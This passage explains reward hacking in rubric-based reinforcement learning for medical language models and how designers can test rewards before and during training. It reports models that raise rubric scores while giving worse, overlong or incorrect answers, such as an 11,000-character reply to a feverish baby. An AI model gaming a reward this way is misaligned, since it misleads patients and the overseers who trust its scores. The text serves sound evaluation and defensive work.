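Three of the same researchers later helped study how these rewards fail. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with different judges and checked their verdicts against a panel of three stronger language models. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria it newly credited at the start of training and 65 per cent later. Often a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

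Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The researchers suggest that the rubrics' content explains this. About 90 per cent of the weight went to including something and only 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong. The study used no human judges. It also trained each model only once, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result over several runs.

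In that study, medical training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on doctors' criteria for an appropriate response from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Requiring responses to meet related criteria together raised the appropriateness score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training.

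### Testing a reward before training

A designer can detect some of these faults by editing texts and seeing how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows the change in reward points under an ordinary rubric and under one that groups related criteria and adds conditions that void a group.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary rubric | Grouped rubric |
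|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved both rewards by about one point. Removing the key advice lowered the reward under the ordinary rubric by no more than that.

For the medical summariser, a designer could take good summaries written by doctors and delete an allergy, multiply a dose by ten, or remove the "no" from "no chest pain". Each edit should lower the reward by much more than rewording does. Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to reject a reward without training anything. Suppose a rubric has three essential criteria, three important ones and four optional ones, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, for a total of 6.3. Deleting the allergy loses 1.0 and adding four optional details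 gains 1.2, so the more dangerous summary scores 0.2 points higher, or about 0.03 after dividing by the total.

Doctors can also rank pairs of summaries, and the designer can check whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind of agreement and warns that the measure is misleading if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

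Ordinary summaries are an easy test, however, so doctors should also judge summaries that score unusually high. The designer can have the untrained model write 64 summaries of each record, keep the one with the highest reward, and ask doctors to compare it with a random one without knowing which is which. If they prefer the random summary, training on the reward would probably do harm. With 100 such comparisons the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a 55 per cent preference for the high-scoring summaries could easily be due to chance.

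### Testing it during training

A reward that combines scores for support by the record, coverage and brevity may pass these tests, but full training can still produce kinds of summary that the 64 samples did not include. The designer should therefore keep checking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable routine, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the policy's outputs on new prompts every 20 training steps. A growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met is the warning sign.

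The training reward gives no such warning. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it kept rising while the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Adding a second judge with the same rubric isn't enough either, because the panel noticed the decline in overall quality only when it judged without the rubric. At least one of the hospital's judges should see only the record and the summary.

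The designer can learn what each of the three rewards contributes by training once with all of them and once with each left out, then having doctors rate the results. Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar test by removing parts of their rubrics. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent without the pitfall criteria and rose to 38.8 without the importance labels. They suspected that language models write poor pitfall criteria because anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes expertise. Removing a reward can also seem harmless because another reward overlaps with it. Given Booth and colleagues' results, the designer should repeat the comparison with a second model or learning algorithm before dropping a reward.

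Length and copying need separate checks. A sentence copied from an old entry is fully supported by the record but may list a drug that the patient has since stopped taking. The designer can have doctors compare the trained model with controls like Ladhak and colleagues', matched to it for length as well as copying. Shortening the output may not fix the problems caused by a bad reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting the trained model's answers by 42 per cent did not change their appropriateness.

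The final test should use new records and the decisions that the summaries are meant to support. Some doctors would decide from the summary alone, while others would have the full record and enough time to decide carefully. If one summary in 100 causes a serious error, a test on 100 records has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem. The hospital would need about 300 records for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error.
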